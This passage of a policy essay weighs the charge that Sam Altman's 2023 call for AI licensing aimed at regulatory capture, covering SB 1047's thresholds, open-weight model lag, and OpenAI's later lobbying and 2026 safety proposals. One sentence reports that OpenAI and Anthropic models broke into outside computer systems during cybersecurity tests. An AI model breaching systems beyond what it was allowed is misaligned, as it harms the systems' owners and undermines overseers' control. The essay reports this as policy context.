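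The post may have been a clarification of what Altman told Hirono or a retreat from what he told Welch, since it mentions no duties for startups or open-source projects.

The exemption might not have lasted the nearly twenty years that Jabberwocking expected, because OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would exceed experts in most fields within ten years. A startup founded in 2023 could have reached the threshold by then. The post also doesn't address Howard's objection, because he was worried about who would control the models above the threshold. Its answer to scams and fake videos is roughly the same as that of the defenders of existing law, so it would have disappointed anyone who wanted rules from the first release.

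### Standards without a licence

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) is by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which has issued more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He says broadcasters' licences were meant to promote competition and diverse voices as well as prevent interference, but the industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed. The licences ended up protecting the companies that held them. He calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because he would keep the standards and the new agency but drop the licence.

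His standards would apply to every provider of AI and would cover a product's effects, not its design. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC didn't tell the manufacturer how to build Elmo, but the toy had to meet FCC limits on interference. Government, industry and civil society would write the AI standards together, and the agency would approve and enforce them. Altman's written testimony also asked for a broad range of experts to help develop standards, but only for models that needed a licence or registration.

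If developers didn't need a licence, the agency couldn't reserve the market for a few approved companies. The comparison with broadcasting exaggerates this advantage somewhat, because airwaves are scarce, whereas an AI agency could license everyone who passed its tests. The cost of compliance would remain and would now fall on small developers as well as large ones. That cost might be tolerable if the standards were as simple as Elmo's. Companies could also capture the agency in the way the former chairman describes at the FCC, especially if they helped to write its standards.

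He argues that licensing can't control open models, and compares them to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. But his own standards would be hard to enforce against someone who modifies a downloaded model at home. The FCC can trace a pirate station by its signal, while an AI agency might not know about the model until it had caused harm.

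## What later events say about the dispute

After he testified in 2023, Altman expected Congress to set up a basic framework for advanced AI. "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something," he told Axios in September 2026 (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). Congress had not done so by then, so there is no federal licence whose effect on startups can be studied, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

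### Whether a licence would have reached small developers

The nearest test is a California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Developers wouldn't have needed anyone's permission to train or release a model, so it was not a licensing law. They would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care that the model didn't help anyone cause a disaster. The bill's drafters still had to decide which models to cover, as Ossoff had told Altman any licensing law must.

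The rules covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost threshold was about 167 times the $600,000 that a Hacker News commenter quoted for Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists and nearly all startups would have been exempt.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta had released by then, would also have fallen below the threshold. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. If Altman's licence had used a similar threshold, it would not have covered any open model of the time.

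SB 1047 might still have affected them indirectly. A developer's duty of care extended to copies that other people had modified, unless the modification was itself a huge training run costing more than $10 million. If Meta had released a model above the threshold, it would have had to take precautions against what people did with $300 adaptations like Vicuna. A company in that position might decide not to release its model.

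A compute threshold can also cover more developers over time. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. A law with only a compute threshold would then reach much smaller companies without an amendment. SB 1047's cost condition guarded against this. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but the $100 million figure would have changed only with inflation.

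That protection for small developers left a gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, excluding research and failed attempts. V3 was one of the best open models in the world, yet SB 1047 would probably not have covered it. Newsom vetoed the bill for a similar reason, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A regulator who agreed with him would have to cover cheaper models too.

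The best open models have also grown. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. Size is a poor guide to cost, and Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes Moonshot as competing with "far, far fewer resources" than OpenAI and Anthropic. But if Congress had set a capability threshold at GPT-4's level in 2023, that threshold would now cover many models that anyone can download.

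Legislators have kept trying to spare small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements by developer size. One of its sponsors said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The critics were right that a threshold could fall, but so far lawmakers have given small developers more protection than they expected.

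### Two predictions about open source

In 2023, one commenter predicted that the open-source community would catch up with OpenAI in "at most a year or two". Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, offers a way to check this. He measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days between its publication and the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives the dates of the earlier releases.

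| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

Llama 3.1 came out 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. So within two years of the hearing, open-weight models had twice matched OpenAI models that were only a few months old. The commenter was right if catching up meant reaching the level OpenAI had in May 2023, but wrong if it meant matching OpenAI's newest model, because OpenAI kept improving its models.

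The commenter was also wrong about who would close the gap. Meta and DeepSeek closed most of it, and they are well-funded companies, not a community of volunteers. A Hacker News commenter explained in 2026 that anyone with a laptop can write an improvement to ordinary open-source software and show that it works, but testing a change to a language model requires enough money to run the training.

The same commenter expected in 2023 that OpenAI would never make another jump as big as the first ChatGPT, which also looks wrong. By August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, OpenAI had credited an internal version of its Astra model with advances on ten major open problems in mathematics.

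The commenter who thought OpenAI's moat would lie in its products bet that no open-source product using a language model would appear within a year. This was wrong. GPT4All, an open-source program for chatting with a model on one's own computer, was already available, and in November 2023 the open-source browser Brave added an assistant that ran on Meta's Llama 2.

But the commenter's reason for the bet has held up better. Altman told senators in May 2025 that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, even though they could have used DeepSeek-R1 for free. Programmers may be less loyal. One wrote on Hacker News in 2026 that switching among a dozen models from four providers was as easy as "flipping a toggle" in a code editor.

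### How far behind open models are now

On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the proprietary ones with 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger.

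Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This difference may be partly because some developers tune their open models to the public tests.

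Sernau had written in the Google memo that open models could eclipse OpenAI. They haven't, but OpenAI hasn't been able to leave them behind either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model was three points behind the leader on another index, at 60% of the price. OpenAI evidently didn't need a licence to survive, as the commenters who pointed to computing costs had argued, but it could still have profited from one. If a review delayed each open-weight release by six months and OpenAI's own models got through faster, a three-month lead would become a nine-month lead.

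### OpenAI's record when governments proposed rules

OpenAI was already lobbying against some AI rules before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. TIME reported in June 2023, from documents it had obtained, that the company had urged European officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act. Some legislators wanted to class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have imposed strict testing and documentation requirements. OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, though people could put it to high-risk uses. This position was close to Montgomery's precision regulation. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk.

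Eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave. This fits his statement to Hirono that licensing was not for existing models. In both places, he was more willing to accept rules for future systems than for the ones OpenAI was selling.

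OpenAI then opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that it would slow innovation and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules. Two former OpenAI employees complained publicly that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when it was proposed. The letter also somewhat weakens the critics' case that OpenAI wanted to suppress open source, because OpenAI tried to stop a bill that might have discouraged Meta from publishing its largest future models. However, the bill would also have bound OpenAI itself.

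By 2025, according to Axios (2025), the leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies for growth and for beating China. On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opposed new AI rules. Cruz compared SB 1047 to a "California DMV for AI model registration" and said it had lost overwhelmingly, although the legislature had passed it. He then asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong's transcript for Tech Policy Press, 2025).

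Altman answered this loaded question by saying that people would switch to foreign products if rules held American companies back. He didn't defend a lighter kind of approval. When asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it", while the other three witnesses said yes. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't, but added that learning more about how the world works had made him "more afraid" that regulation "could go too far".

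Microsoft had also changed its position. Nine days after the 2023 hearing, its president, Brad Smith, had proposed licences for highly capable models. Now he sat beside Altman and warned against requiring approval before release.

In June 2026 Altman lobbied Congress on AI regulation. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government their models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that Altman wanted more money for the Commerce Department's testing and more scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons. He also urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval.

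In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) did ask for a law requiring the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. It also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework was in place. Taken with its lobbying, the proposal meant that officials would have to test a model but couldn't stop OpenAI from releasing it. In 2023 Altman had told Kennedy that a model should have to pass its tests before release.

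On one reading of this record, Altman never had a settled plan to win a licence. Someone with such a plan would hardly have told a Senate committee that prior approval would be disastrous, or lobbied against it a year later, when open models were stronger than in 2023 and Congress was considering legislation. He had also raised his stated reason for the change before, when he warned Welch in 2023 that an agency might let China move ahead.

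The less flattering reading is that Altman's position followed OpenAI's commercial interest. In 2023 a licence for future models would have put no immediate burden on OpenAI, and asking for one won over the senators. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing new models every few months, so a licence could have delayed its own products, and the new administration disliked regulation. This reading explains the reversal well, but it doesn't show that Altman wanted to shut out competitors in 2023, when he might just as easily have wanted goodwill.

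### Altman's indirect interests

Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true of direct ownership but incomplete. OpenAI later disclosed on its website that he had an interest through a Y Combinator fund, which had invested a small amount in the company before he worked there full-time. In late 2024 Altman said he had once held another interest, through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia, and had sold it.

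Altman's other investments were probably worth far more to him. He had put $375 million into Helion, a company trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion, and was its chairman. Six days before the 2023 hearing, Microsoft agreed to buy power from Helion. He also had a large stake in Reddit, which gave OpenAI access to its data under a 2024 agreement.

All this weakens the impression that Altman had nothing to gain except health insurance, but it is poor evidence that he wanted licensing in order to get rich. Helion gains when any company builds data centres, including OpenAI's competitors, so a rule that kept those competitors small could have hurt Helion.

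### What OpenAI has asked for since July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic made a similar disclosure. On 29 July Altman met lawmakers and told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). He had also talked with the White House about building tools that would let the government slow AI development if necessary.

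On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a fuller request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, including common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and tell any organisation whose systems a model had broken into. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, reported that the company was worried about AI accelerating its own development.

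*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" to the list. That would be close to the approval Altman had lobbied against in June. But Lehane mentions such a gate only as one OpenAI had introduced for Astra, before wider use inside the company. He doesn't ask for a licence, but he does want governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, though he doesn't say who could order a company to stop.

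Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including one on auditors and one on independent safety assessments. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them, and said the recent jump in capabilities had changed its view. All four had already passed the legislature by then, so OpenAI risked little by endorsing them. Six days later he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside audits. But on 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

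Lehane's exemption is for startups, small developers and researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier". Altman told the senators much the same in 2023, but now even a small company is near the frontier if its open-weight model is three months behind the leader. Lehane writes that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI signed a July letter defending open models, though it was a later signer (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It had also released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

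The monitoring rule could still be a problem for open models. OpenAI can monitor how its models are used because they run on computers it controls. A developer that publishes its weights can monitor its own use of the model, but not how others use it on their own computers. If Congress required monitoring of every use, no developer of a frontier model with open weights could comply. If it required monitoring only during development and inside the company, Moonshot could comply just as OpenAI could. Lehane's post doesn't specify which kind of monitoring the rule would require.

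There is also a commercial reason, unrelated to open source, to want compulsory rules. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*, reports that Altman promised in September to slow AI without waiting for a law. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, so it has a reason to want them bound too. Altman would have this reason whether he was mainly worried about the technology or about competition from Anthropic.

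### The charge on Hacker News in 2026

Some Hacker News users were making the same accusation in 2026. One called OpenAI's policy proposals "a blueprint for regulatory capture" and objected to mandatory evaluations of frontier models. The commenter thought OpenAI and Anthropic lacked moats and could only "use fear and control" to create them. In a discussion of funding for open-source AI, another user wanted governments to force companies to publish their weights, and contrasted this with "the regulatory capture that Dario is trying", referring to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

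These are individual comments, the first from a thread of only four, so they show that some people still made the charge but not how many believed it. The charge understandably spread to Anthropic. In July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation helps developers of open models catch up cheaply, as it helped Vicuna's developers, so a crackdown on it would protect Anthropic's lead more directly than an audit would. Amodei's stated reasons were that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States and that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic didn't sign the July letter, but it said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

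The argument about computing costs had also returned, with much larger sums involved. One commenter in the funding discussion estimated that the Manhattan Project had cost about $40 billion in today's money, and noted that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single round. Another doubted that companies would keep paying to train leading models and then give them away, since they might never earn the money back. If that commenter is right, open models could fall behind even without regulation.
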